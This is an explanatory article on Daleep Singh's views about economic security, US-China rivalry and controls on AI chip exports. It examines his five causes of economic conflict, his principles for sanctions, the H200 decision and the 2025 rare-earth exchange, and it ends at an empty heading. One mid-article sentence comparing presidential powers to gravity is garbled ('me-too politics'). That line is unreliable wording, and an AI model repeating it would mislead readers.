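# Daleep Singh on technology competition with China, economic security and de-risking

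## Who Daleep Singh is and why they expect economic rivalry to last

Daleep Singh is an American economist who helped run United States economic policy towards Russia and China under President Joe Biden and is now chief global economist at PGIM, a large asset manager. Singh's central claim is that the major powers cannot fight each other directly without risking nuclear war, so they fight through trade, finance and technology, and will keep doing so for a long time. Singh therefore recommends restricting few things, each for a stated purpose, and spending more public money to build capacity at home and with allies.

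According to PGIM's official biography, *Daleep Singh*, Singh spent most of a private-sector career on the trading floor at Goldman Sachs. At the Treasury, Singh was a deputy assistant secretary for international affairs and later assistant secretary for financial markets. Singh then headed the markets group at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and led the work on most of the Fed's emergency programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic. From February 2021 to June 2022, Singh was deputy national security adviser for international economics at the White House and helped to design the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine (PGIM 2025). Singh held the same post again from February 2024 until the Biden administration ended in January 2025. Singh worked at PGIM between the two terms and returned there on 21 April 2025.

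Until January 2025, Singh was speaking for the Biden administration. CSIS's *2024 Global Development Forum* (2024) records a speech Singh gave on 18 April 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It opens with a long account of Biden's record on jobs and inflation, in an election year. Nine months later, in the speech and interview transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Daleep Singh outlines five principles*, Singh said that the administration had already followed the limits on sanctions that the speech proposed, though often in ways "that have never been made public", which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

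Since leaving office, Singh has been freer to criticise. In a July 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, *The Right Way to Wield America's Economic Power*, Singh (2025) faulted Biden's decision to stop the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. But as an economist at the asset manager PGIM, Singh has a different interest to declare. In December 2025 Singh told investors in Abu Dhabi that "economic security is now an asset class and a generational opportunity", in remarks published as PGIM's *The Five Forces of The Old Normal* (2025). PGIM benefits if clients believe this. However, Singh's diagnosis predates the second White House job. In a PGIM webcast from Singh's first period there, Singh was already explaining the economy through five "structural shocks".

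### The vocabulary

*Economic statecraft* is the use of economic penalties or inducements to pursue foreign policy aims. The United States and its allies used both in their policy on Russia's central bank reserves. In 2022 they froze more than $300 billion of the reserves, and they later used the interest to back $50 billion of support for Ukraine. The freeze was a *restrictive tool*, a measure that cuts or threatens economic links, such as sanctions, export controls, tariffs or investment restrictions. *Positive tools* offer a partner some gain. With a sovereign loan guarantee, for instance, the United States promises to cover a foreign government's debt to private lenders, who then charge that government less interest.

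*Economic security* means protecting a country against harm done through its economic dependence on others or through rivals' use of its technology. European governments pursued it by looking for new gas suppliers after Russia cut their supply. The danger in dependence usually comes from a *chokepoint*, which is a good, technology or service that one country dominates and others cannot quickly replace. China's processing of battery minerals such as cobalt, graphite and lithium is one example. Singh put the market share of the top producers in this processing, chiefly China, at 60 to 90 per cent.

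An *export control* is a rule that bans the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. China's limits on graphite exports are an example. The Biden administration called its approach *small yard, high fence*, meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies, such as the most advanced AI chips, with other trade left open. *De-risking* is reducing dangerous dependence on a country in chosen sectors while continuing to trade with it. A carmaker de-risks if it finds a second source of graphite outside China but still buys Chinese tyres. *Decoupling* is the broad separation of two economies. The 145 per cent tariff that the United States put on many Chinese goods for a few weeks in April 2025 would have moved the two countries much closer to decoupling if it had lasted.

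*Overcapacity* is production capacity well beyond what home and world demand can plausibly absorb. Singh complains that China has overcapacity in solar panels and electric cars. A *spillover* is harm that a restriction does to anyone other than its target, including the country that imposes it. For example, American sanctions on the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in 2018 disrupted aluminium markets around the world.

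### Five causes

Singh starts from how common restrictive economic tools have become. The number of people and organisations under sanctions has grown about tenfold since 2000. The share of advanced economies that screen foreign investment in sensitive sectors rose from less than a third to more than 90 per cent in the decade before his July 2025 essay. Some of the figures are imprecise. Singh said in January 2025 that trade restrictions had tripled in five years, and in July that they had quintupled. He conceded in the January speech that precise data are hard to find in many countries.

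Singh's explanation begins with mutually assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither can gain by attacking. When such powers clash, Singh reasons, their leaders look for ways to hurt the other side without risking annihilation, such as economic penalties. In January 2026, Singh told Statecraft, a policy podcast, that confrontation in economics, technology and energy "is not existential". Singh did not make this nuclear argument in the CSIS speech, saying only that geopolitical competition was back. By September 2024, at an Atlantic Council event in New York, Singh had added it, with the proviso "barring catastrophic miscalculations".

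Deterrence can explain the form that conflict takes but not its timing, because the same arsenals existed in the 1990s. Singh himself attributes the change to Russia and China setting out to challenge an order led by the United States, and his argument depends mostly on that premise. Deterrence also covers only direct clashes between nuclear powers. Russia invaded Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after years of sanctions had failed to dislodge him. Against weaker states, economic pressure may be a step toward force. Singh partly concedes the larger point in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, where he warns that unchecked coercion could set off the wars that governments use it to avoid. If he is right, economic conflict is less safely separated from war than his argument requires.

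Economic rivalry also requires ties that rivals can cut, and many remain. World trade as a share of output has levelled off near its peak, and foreign direct investment runs at well over a trillion dollars a year. Other writers give these ties more weight. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, argues that the United States has been turning chokepoints in finance, information and technology into weapons for over two decades, and that other powers have now found their own. This explanation fits the dates better, because Singh counts the growth in sanctions from 2000, when Singh says the United States still had no serious rival. Great-power rivalry therefore cannot have caused all of that growth.

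Singh also points to domestic politics, arguing that as the political centre weakens, leaders become more willing to give up shared gains for a show of strength. Penalties suit them because they are quick. A president can impose sanctions by executive order, whereas loans and debt relief require taxpayers' money and therefore Congress. Leaders get credit for acting at once, while the greatest harm comes years later. Singh also thinks leaders choose sanctions because war is too dangerous and a statement of disapproval too weak. Analist.nl's *PGIM macro-outlook* (2026) reports a November 2026 forecast in which Singh applied the same reasoning. Singh expected that, with Congress possibly deadlocked in 2027, President Trump would govern more by decree and raise average American import tariffs from about 10 per cent towards 15.

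The point about presidential powers seems to me-too politics what gravity is to falling: hard to dispute.

Presidents usually act alone when they can. Polarisation is a weaker explanation because it cannot account for the trend outside democracies. By Singh's figures, China, a one-party state, increased its sanctions designations by almost 100 per cent in 2024, faster than any other major economy. The essay's American example, the Nippon Steel decision, affected a company from an allied country.

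Another reason is technology, particularly the kind with both civilian and military uses. Singh recalled at CSIS that in the 1990s people saw technology simply as a force for prosperity and peace. Singh now says semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology could change the balance of military power as well as raise growth. A government that lets its companies sell such technology freely may be arming a rival. Singh said two Chinese programmes made this worry concrete: military-civil fusion, which channels civilian technology to the armed forces, and Made in China 2025, a plan for leadership in advanced manufacturing. China, in turn, restricts exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium, which manufacturers in other countries need.

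It is less clear how far this has gone. In the prepared part of the January 2025 speech, Singh said that technology still crossed borders largely unhindered, except for the most sensitive items. Minutes later, answering a question, Singh spoke of "less technology diffusion across borders". Both can be true if the controls are strict but cover few items, but then technology explains only those controls and not the wider use of restrictions.

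Artificial intelligence appears on these lists, but Singh has said little about it in particular, and most of what he has said is about economics. Cranny (2025), in *AI backlash could shape US election in 2028*, reports Singh's prediction that white-collar workers who lose their jobs will turn against AI. In Abu Dhabi, Singh ranked the AI investment boom among the largest in history, behind only nineteenth-century railways, and named AI as one reason demand for energy will soar.

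Energy is one of the five causes. At CSIS, Singh said that clean energy would not fully replace fossil fuels in the near term, and that producers of either could use their supply as a weapon. Answering questions at the Atlantic Council in January 2025, Singh said that full replacement was at least several decades away and that investment in fossil fuel production had plummeted. Singh therefore expected supply and demand to fall out of balance periodically, which producers could exploit. The essay puts more emphasis on rising demand. Russia's cuts in gas to Europe are the standard example of a producer using supply as a weapon. Yet in January 2025 Singh also defended new sanctions on Russian oil, arguing that world supply would comfortably exceed demand over the coming year. Producers can pressure customers when energy is scarce, and customers can punish producers when it is plentiful, so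 energy is a more lasting but less predictable source of conflict than it would be if only scarcity led to pressure.

The disruption of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a hard test of the argument. Singh had named the strait in January 2025 as a place where Iran and its allies exerted pressure. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* found that growth forecasts for 2026 stayed largely intact because energy markets adjusted quickly, governments provided support and investment in AI was strong. Inflation, debt burdens and food insecurity still rose. Singh was right that the strait could be used to exert pressure, but the world economy withstood the disruption better than talk of chronic insecurity might suggest.

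The last cause is the "psychological scar" that Singh says the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine left on officials and company leaders. A firm that buys every part from its cheapest supplier saves money until that supplier stops delivering. Using a second supplier or keeping more stock costs more in ordinary years but protects the firm when deliveries stop. After several bad years in a row, governments became willing to bear that cost, and some used tariffs to make companies bear it too. This shift didn't require a hostile country, since a virus can disrupt a supply chain just as an embargo can.

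Singh's list varies slightly. The *Foreign Affairs* essay omits the shocks, and in Abu Dhabi he replaced shocks and polarisation with government deficits and industrial policy. Rivalry, technology and energy appear in every version. Singh says the forces reinforce one another, which is plausible but makes it hard to tell how much each contributes, or how many would have to fade before the use of penalties fell.

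### The "old normal"

Singh calls the resulting world the "old normal". In PGIM's *Rethinking Risk and Global Power with Jake Sullivan*, a podcast with Biden's former national security adviser, Singh describes it as a return to the contested, fragmented conditions that prevailed for most of history before the Cold War ended, and treats the three calm decades after 1989 as the exception. Singh sees a closer match in the years between 1870 and the First World War, but judges today's outlook "less dire".

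The comparison shows that countries can trade heavily with one another and still be rivals, so commerce does not guarantee peace. It also helps explain the backlash against trade. The economics writer Ryan Avent, in *The end of two globalizations*, describes how cheap American grain pushed down land rents in Europe, while relative wages fell in the Americas. From 1870 to 1910, the ratio of wages to land rents fell by 1.7 per cent a year in the United States, while it rose by 2.5 per cent a year in Britain. Integration hurt some people on both sides of the Atlantic, much as Singh says the globalisation of the 1990s did serious harm to many workers and communities.

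But nuclear weapons did not exist in 1913, so the first step in Singh's account has no counterpart in that period, and the rivalry then ended in war, the outcome he expects deterrence to prevent. Trade was also becoming more integrated in the decades before 1914, and the fragmentation came afterwards. In EconoFact's *A Brief History of Globalization* (2024), the economic historian Christopher Meissner places the tariff war and the closing of capital flows in the 1930s. Long-run data in the Society of Professional Economists' *Continental drift* show that trade's share of output did not fully recover until the early 1980s. This is evidence that a broken trading system can stay broken for decades, but it took two world wars and a depression to break that one. One episode with such different causes cannot show how long the present rivalry will last, so Singh's forecast has to rest on the five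 causes.

### The balance Singh wants

To live with a lasting rivalry, Singh called at CSIS for a "new equilibrium" that balances, among other things, efficiency with resilience and competition with interdependence. Balancing efficiency with resilience means that governments should accept somewhat more expensive supply chains in return for ones that survive a shock. Singh also argues that the United States should compete hard with its rivals, China above all, and protect its industries, while keeping a productive economic relationship with them, because the world economy is not zero-sum. In Abu Dhabi Singh ruled out both a return to unrestricted globalisation and a retreat into self-sufficiency.

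Economists disagree about how to balance efficiency and resilience. The IMF (2026) presented two of the positions side by side in June 2026. Jeffry Frieden stressed that economic coercion harms efficiency, innovation, credibility and even cohesion at home. Kim Ruhl replied that resilience is essential even if it reduces efficiency, and that the United States must use tariffs, sanctions and industrial strategy to get it. Singh accepts the harms Frieden lists and much of the policy Ruhl recommends. Singh never quantifies, in the speeches or the essay, how much efficiency a given amount of resilience is worth, so the balance becomes definite only when someone decides which goods and technologies to restrict.

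## Which technologies and goods Singh would restrict

Singh's speeches set conditions for restricting trade but do not list what to restrict. Singh (2025), in *The world needs a common vision*, the text of a speech given four days before the Biden administration ended, proposed five principles for the use of restrictive tools. Put as questions, they make a working test:

1. Does the measure serve a clear and achievable objective? Officials should state the aim beforehand and review it afterwards, and the target should know which behaviour it is being punished for.
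2. Does its force match its expected effect and spillovers? The answer depends on how many countries join, whether the target can find a substitute, and how exposed the United States is to a reply.
3. Will it affect the target's decisions? Economists can estimate the damage, but judging whether the damage will move a leader takes political intelligence.
4. Do allies and companies support it? Allies make evasion harder and add legitimacy. Banks and exporters have to carry the measure out, so the government owes them clear instructions.
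5. Can the government adjust it when the effects or the circumstances turn out differently than expected?

Singh worded the first principle for "economic and financial sanctions", which are a different tool from export controls. But he also said that all five principles had "animated" the logic of the "small yard, high fence" controls, and six months later the *Foreign Affairs* essay applied the first one to restrictive tools in general. So it is fair to apply the principles to technology, though the question about decisions fits badly. Sanctions are usually meant to persuade, while a ban on selling chips can work without changing Beijing's decisions, because its purpose is to keep the chips out of China. Singh allows for this when he lists degrading a target's capabilities among the legitimate objectives. For export controls, it is more useful to ask how the target will respond, and above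 all whether it will learn to make the product itself.

The principles also cover how to restrict in more detail than what to restrict. Singh partly addressed what to restrict in March 2026, in Columbia Energy Exchange's *Daleep Singh on the Need for a US Industrial Policy Playbook*. He said officials should first ask which technologies are truly foundational for economic growth, national security or both, and then identify those in which the United States leads or expects to lead. Next, they should ask whether the target could get the technology elsewhere and how many other suppliers would join the control. Last, they should simulate many rounds of retaliation and check that the United States still comes out ahead.

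The word "growth" in that first step matters because almost any useful technology contributes to growth. A control meant to slow the Chinese economy therefore lacks the fairly definite limit of one that keeps AI chips from the Chinese military. Singh told Statecraft in January 2026 that export controls harm China's ability to grow and raise its productivity. He presented this as an effect of the controls, not their aim, but a government that came to treat it as the aim could justify restricting a very wide range of technologies.

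### What Singh has said about AI and chips

In January 2024, between his two White House jobs, Singh told an interviewer at the University of Houston (2024) that there "have to be some controls" where American technology advances China's military in ways that could harm the United States. The examples were the most advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Singh described such controls as a defensive addition to a policy that should consist mostly of domestic investment, and said the United States should not act alone.

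A year later, answering questions after the Atlantic Council speech, Singh borrowed a word from Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, saying "we're all apocaloptimists now". Singh explained that one could be wildly optimistic about technology as long as it doesn't make humans extinct. He didn't elaborate on extinction but returned to the balance of military power, the reason he gave for controlling such technologies.

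Singh's most specific remarks concern the H200, a chip made by Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule allowing Nvidia to sell it to China. Singh told Statecraft the next day that the United States was giving up "small yard, high fence" for "monetization", which he compared to a drawbridge with a toll, and called the change a "seismic error". He said supporters of the sales hoped to tax China's AI growth, spend the money on American research and keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

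Singh called that dependence "a myth". He said the Chinese government had ordered state-owned enterprises in 2022, in a directive known as Document 79, to remove American chips by 2027. He argued that China would therefore use the H200 only until Huawei, its main chip designer, had something comparable, perhaps in late 2027. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because much of China's AI industry consists of private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. An order to state-owned firms is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what those companies will buy.

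In these remarks, Singh does not set a performance limit for chips, say whether controls should cover AI models as well as hardware, or explain how to weigh a chip's civilian uses against its military ones.

Singh has been clearer about what he would not restrict. In April 2022, when US inflation was very high, he said that tariffs on goods such as bicycles, clothing and underwear, left over from the 2018 trade war, "serve no strategic purpose". According to the South China Morning Post's *US could lower China tariffs to combat inflation, White House adviser suggests*, Singh would have kept the tariffs on goods tied to critical supply chains, foundational technologies and national security. He also suggested that China might lift some of its non-strategic tariffs in return.

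This would have been a large change. Gordon (2022) reported in *The Biden administration is blaming record high inflation* that US tariffs on Chinese goods averaged 19.3 per cent and covered more than two-thirds of US imports from China. Biden kept most of them, so Singh's clearest statement about which goods should not be restricted did not become policy.

### Bicycles, AI chips and older chips

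Singh has not applied all five principles to particular goods in these speeches and interviews. The verdicts that follow come from an outside application of the test and are not Singh's own.

A tariff on Chinese bicycles has a possible objective, which is to give negotiators something to trade away. Singh conceded in 2022 that the tariffs may have created leverage, and Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, told Congress that no negotiator "walks away from leverage". But the leverage had achieved little. After almost four years of tariffs, Tai acknowledged that China did not intend to make meaningful reforms to its economic model. China's trade surplus with the United States had grown by 25 per cent in 2021, to $396.6 billion. The United States had also acted alone, and American shoppers bore much of the cost. The bicycle tariff does well only on the last question, since the government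 could have lifted it without a new law.

In January 2026 Singh admitted that he was surprised by how much short-term leverage Trump's much broader tariffs had produced. But the partners that gave way were mostly allies, such as the European Union and Japan. China retaliated, so the case for using a bicycle tariff to win concessions from Beijing is still weak.

The case for restricting frontier AI chips is much stronger. Denying them to China's military is a clear objective, and whether it is achievable depends mainly on what substitutes China has. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200 decision, a speaker said that chip was six times better than the best one then available to China. If this is roughly right, a ban on the H200 or anything stronger has a large effect. The spillovers are also large, including lost sales for American companies and Chinese retaliation. For example,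 Liu (2025) recounts in *China's Long Economic War* that China banned exports of several metals immediately after new American chip controls in December 2024.

Coordination between countries is easier than for most goods because few countries are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Coordination with the chip companies is harder. Singh said on Columbia Energy Exchange that American firms have an "overwhelming incentive" to sell cutting-edge technology to U.S. rivals, so for them coordination largely means obeying a rule they would rather not have. Frontier chips pass the test for as long as China can't replace them, and because chips improve quickly, officials have to keep revisiting the limit.

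The term "older-generation chips" covers two very different kinds of chip. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best, but it was still far ahead of anything made in China when the sales were approved, so under the test it counts much like a frontier chip. Singh calls the simple chips in cars, household appliances and medical equipment "lagging-edge" and lists them among the products in which China has a dominant share and could cut off others. An American export ban would accomplish very little against a country that makes such chips in bulk. The danger with these chips comes from imports, and the remedy is to have factories elsewhere. Singh put the revival of older-chip supply chains among the projects that need public investment, and the Biden administration also raised tariffs on Chinese chips in 2024.

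In these examples, whether to restrict a good depends mostly on which country relies on the other for it. Where China needs an American product for military purposes, a control may work. Where the United States depends on China, a control is pointless and investment makes more sense. Where neither country depends much on the other, as with bicycles, the government can leave trade alone.

### Whether the yard stayed small

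The modern chip controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limit. Singh was out of government both times, so neither rule can be attributed to him.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the 2022 controls as a paradigm shift from a "sliding scale" to "freeze-in-place". Under a sliding scale, China may buy chips that are some distance behind the best, so the limit rises as the best chips improve. A freeze keeps the limit fixed, so each year the gap between what Chinese companies and everyone else may buy widens, and more products exceed the limit, even if officials don't change the rule.

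The AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 was the biggest expansion. It extended licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps on how many chips a large middle group of countries could buy. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models. Three days later, Singh said in the Atlantic Council speech that American restrictions on technology "remain narrow and targeted".

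This was defensible if one counts technologies, because the rule dealt with a single family of products, but the controls had grown to cover a very large number of countries. "Small yard" refers only to the number of technologies, so it is a poor guide to how much trade a control will affect. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

The administration then alternately tightened and loosened its controls. Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, writes that it halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia in July that it could resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their China sales in exchange for licences. That autumn the administration extended its restrictions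 on listed Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, then suspended the extension as part of a truce with Beijing. The H200 rule followed in January 2026.

In the same month, Congress was taking a growing interest in restricting remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre over the internet. If the aim is to deny China computing power, it would be logical to cover rented chips, wherever they are. That would be harder to reconcile with selling H200s to China directly, since a company that can buy the chips under licence has less need to rent them.

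Singh had expected the controls to grow. *Déjà new* (PGIM Fixed Income, 2024), the slides for his Houston lecture on 18 January 2024 (University of Houston, *Science, Economics and Technology for Houston Lecture (SETH)*, 2024), forecast "a rapid increase in export controls" and an expansion of both the "small yard" of restricted technologies and the "high fence" around it. The range of restricted technologies did expand over the next year, but the restrictions loosened from the middle of 2025, when the government began to license chips it had previously blocked.

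The slides also included an earlier, seven-part version of the principles. One was that a measure must be sustainable over the medium term to have an appreciable impact. In his 2025 list, Singh does not require sustainability, only flexibility. This omission is unfortunate for chip controls, because their effects build up over years as one side trains AI systems on better hardware than the other. A policy that changes direction every few months loses much of that benefit while still provoking China to make its own chips.

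In March 2026 Singh warned that the yard and fence would "creep wider and higher" without a strategic anchor. He wanted the government to publish a written definition of both and debate it with Congress. This would make it harder to add new technologies on a whim, but it would do less to prevent controls from growing the way the chip controls did. Officials expanded those mostly by closing gaps, such as a chip designed to sit just below the limit or a subsidiary with a different name, rather than by adding unrelated technologies. A definition that covered "advanced AI chips" would permit both fixes, as well as a limit on rented chips. To keep the yard from growing, the definition would also have to specify how much evasion the government would tolerate.

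### Wider or narrower controls

The best argument for strict controls is that selling the H200 appears to give China something valuable that it could not have got elsewhere. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years, and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. The H200 also exceeded the existing export limit about nine times over. This evidence addresses Singh's question about matching force to effect, and it supports his claim that the sales help a competitor close a gap.

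The value of a ban depends on how long the gap lasts, and the two accounts differ on that. If Huawei has a comparable chip in late 2027, as Singh supposed, refusing to sell in January 2026 gained a little under two years. If Chinese chips stall at about that level, the advantage could last much longer. Two years may still be worth having in a fast-moving field, but it is worth less than a longer advantage and would justify accepting less retaliation.

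Semafor reported that Trump administration officials saw the effect differently. They thought too few H200s would go to China to matter, and said that every sale would need a licence and that the chip was a generation old. The licences do let the government adjust sales, in line with Singh's last principle. But officials had announced no limit on the number, so outsiders could not check the claim that few would go to China. That claim also conflicts with the hope of keeping China dependent on Nvidia, because enough chips to make it dependent would also be enough to matter for its AI industry. Singh's objection depends on volume too, since a small shipment would not help a competitor much.

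Those who favour narrower controls can point to China's response. Rhodium Group says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. A ban that leads the target to build its own industry may shorten the lead it was meant to protect. This is the strongest objection to strict controls under Singh's question about the target's decisions, and he wants officials to estimate such effects in advance. But the effect of the controls is hard to isolate. Singh dates Document 79 to 2022, the same year the controls began, and China had announced its plan to lead in advanced manufacturing seven years earlier. Beijing clearly wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls probably made Chinese companies want them too, since they could no longer count on buying from Nvidia.

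Rhodium Group does not conclude that renewed sales would undo this, and argues that the aim of keeping China dependent on American AI technology no longer fits Beijing's policy. If so, the case against imposing the controls in 2022 is stronger than the case for lifting them now. Chinese companies that have seen Washington cut off supplies once will want a domestic alternative even while they buy American chips, so the United States would lose the benefit of the ban without restoring China's earlier dependence.

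Neither side can settle the matter without an agreed objective. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the H200 licences and the interest in remote access sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to accomplish. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that the 15 per cent deal suggested bans were based on "political whim" rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power. Taking a share of the revenue makes the problem worse because the government then earns more from each additional chip, even though limiting China's military would call for fewer sales.

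## What restrictions cost and the limits Singh proposes

Singh wants few restrictions because they also hurt the country that imposes them. The most obvious harm is lost trade. At the Atlantic Council in January 2025, he said that such measures weaken or cut "economic bonds that took decades to build" and can hurt households and businesses immediately. A president can impose a tariff in a day, but a manufacturer that loses its supplier may need years to find another.

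The losses can also spread. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, describes research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop". When one country pulls out of a shared market, the market becomes less useful to everyone still in it, so others have more reason to leave. All of them end up poorer, even though each government may be acting sensibly. Officials could miss this loop if they weighed spillovers one measure at a time, as they might under Singh's test.

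### Hedging and mBridge

Restrictions also give other countries a reason to hedge, Singh's term for reducing their dependence on the United States. His main example is mBridge, a platform on which central banks settle payments in digital versions of their own currencies. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, which must obey American sanctions, so Washington can block a payment between two foreign companies. A payment in digital yuan on mBridge doesn't have to pass through an American bank.

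Singh said that China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had joined the project. He also said that several non-aligned G20 economies had signed up, though of the participants he named, only Saudi Arabia fits that description. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had recently left, and Singh worried that China could now set the rules on privacy, security and sanctions enforcement. He conceded that the volumes were far too small to matter to the world economy but said, without giving a figure, that they were already large enough to cover a significant portion of Russia's purchases of Chinese goods with military uses.

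The dollar's position has barely weakened. Researchers at the same event put its share of the world's foreign exchange reserves at 57 per cent, two points lower than a year before, and found that no single rival currency had gained the share it lost. Fishman reports that the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 froze Russia's reserves, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Those currencies carried the same risk because their governments had joined the freeze.

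This supports Singh's advice to act with allies, but hedging can still do harm. China launched its own payment system, CIPS, in 2015, after Washington had sanctioned Russia over Crimea, although those sanctions weren't aimed at China. Fishman counts about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries, and thinks Beijing wants a spare system that it could expand in a crisis, not a replacement for the dollar. If so, the harm from today's sanctions would appear in a future confrontation, when the United States most needed sanctions to work, and the dollar's share of reserves is a poor measure of that harm.

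However, restraint alone would not stop mBridge. Singh said it addresses "a genuine market need", because it is faster and cheaper than the older dollar-based system. He wanted the United States to build a better platform with the central banks of the euro area, Japan and Britain, and to get SWIFT, the bank messaging network, to settle payments as well. He called the Biden administration's efforts on this "utterly lacking in ambition".

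### Why Singh sees no "knockout blow" against China

In 2022 Singh told a conference in Frankfurt that no country was too big to sanction. When an interviewer asked in January 2025 whether he still thought so, he said "absolutely", but added that "you'd better know what you're getting into". By Singh's figures, China's economy is ten times larger than Russia's and its banking sector thirty times larger. China also has $3 trillion in foreign reserves and several times that in domestic savings. Singh concluded that there is "no knockout blow" without enormous spillovers, which Western democracies might not accept.

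Singh can hold both views because sanctioning a country is different from forcing it to give in. The United States can blacklist a Chinese bank. But cutting off all of China's big banks would also stop payments to the foreign companies that trade through them, and Beijing could use its savings to support the banks in the meantime. WWSG's *The case for avalanche decoupling from China* similarly argues that capital controls and reserves could probably protect China's banks from a sudden shock, while stock markets around the world plummeted and neutral countries looked for ways to keep trading.

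The reserves are the weakest part of the comparison. Russia had large reserves too, and the G7 froze much of them. China's $3 trillion protects it only to the extent that Western governments can't reach the money or won't risk freezing it. They would have good reason to avoid that risk, but in that case China is protected by the damage a freeze would do to everyone else.

China can also retaliate much more forcefully than Russia. Singh said it accounts for almost a third of world manufacturing, as much as the United States, India, Japan, Germany and South Korea combined. It has already put economic pressure on smaller partners such as Lithuania and Australia, and Singh warned that it had not yet exploited its dominance in products such as pharmaceutical ingredients, batteries and port cranes. Three months later, China used one of its chokepoints against the United States.

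### The exchange of 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, with by far the highest on China. China responded with export controls on certain rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. According to Fishman, within weeks Ford had temporarily shut a factory that makes the Explorer, and Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. The Trump administration agreed to reduce tariffs if China suspended the controls. In June it announced a "framework deal," which Farrell treats as a turning point.

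The truce broke down over an export control. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which covers the subsidiaries of listed companies, took effect on 29 September, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff but, Fortune (2025) reported, dropped the plan after meeting Xi Jinping. They met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, according to the South China Morning Post.

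The two leaders reached a deal in October, and the main American concessions took effect on 10 November. Most of the deal only suspended measures for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the terms. The United States paused the Affiliates Rule, kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold and halved a separate 20 per cent tariff over fentanyl. China suspended its October controls and the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March, and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

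The fate of the April controls is less clear. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and called this the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls dating back to 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the status of the April controls as ambiguous in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Licences are also weaker than repeal, since Beijing can stop issuing them.

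The United States (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026) and China (The Express Tribune, *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026) have both extended their truce to 10 January 2027. Both have continued to impose new restrictions during the truce. In June 2026 Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China put ten American firms on its export control list, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* described China's move as largely symbolic for magnet exports.

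On 16 November the Commerce Department issued another chip rule, this time to stop diversion through five other countries, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Three days later Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen with the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

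Singh was right about retaliation, and Fishman's figures show why it worked. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that a 30 per cent disruption to the US supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. That is a surprisingly large effect for one metal, but even a tenth of it would be many times the export revenue China stood to lose.

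The exchange fits Singh's other warning less well. In his July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he feared a cycle of escalation with "no clear off-ramps". Both times, the two governments found a way to de-escalate, and in the autumn it took them three weeks. Each could see what the other might do next, which looks more like deterrence than a spiral. The autumn round also complicates Singh's argument because it began with tighter export controls rather than a broad tariff. Singh could reply that a rule covering so many subsidiaries was hardly narrow. Still, a government that sticks to security measures can't count on avoiding retaliation.

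### Why restraint fails

These costs are a reason for governments to use restrictions less. One reason they don't, according to Singh, is that penalties, unlike investments, don't need approval from Congress. He also sees a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but whoever goes first loses. Singh said that a power that limits itself while its rivals do not is bringing "a plastic knife to a gunfight".

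This describes a tariff war well, but it doesn't fit Singh's point about hedging. If overusing sanctions drives countries away from the dollar, the United States would gain from restraint whatever China does. Domestic politics then explains the overuse better than rivalry does. Fishman writes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of the one before, although officials of both parties have warned against overuse since 2016. By Singh's own account, China has issued the fewest explicit sanctions of any major economy, so American presidents were not trying to keep up with it.

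### Modelling, stress tests and a new department

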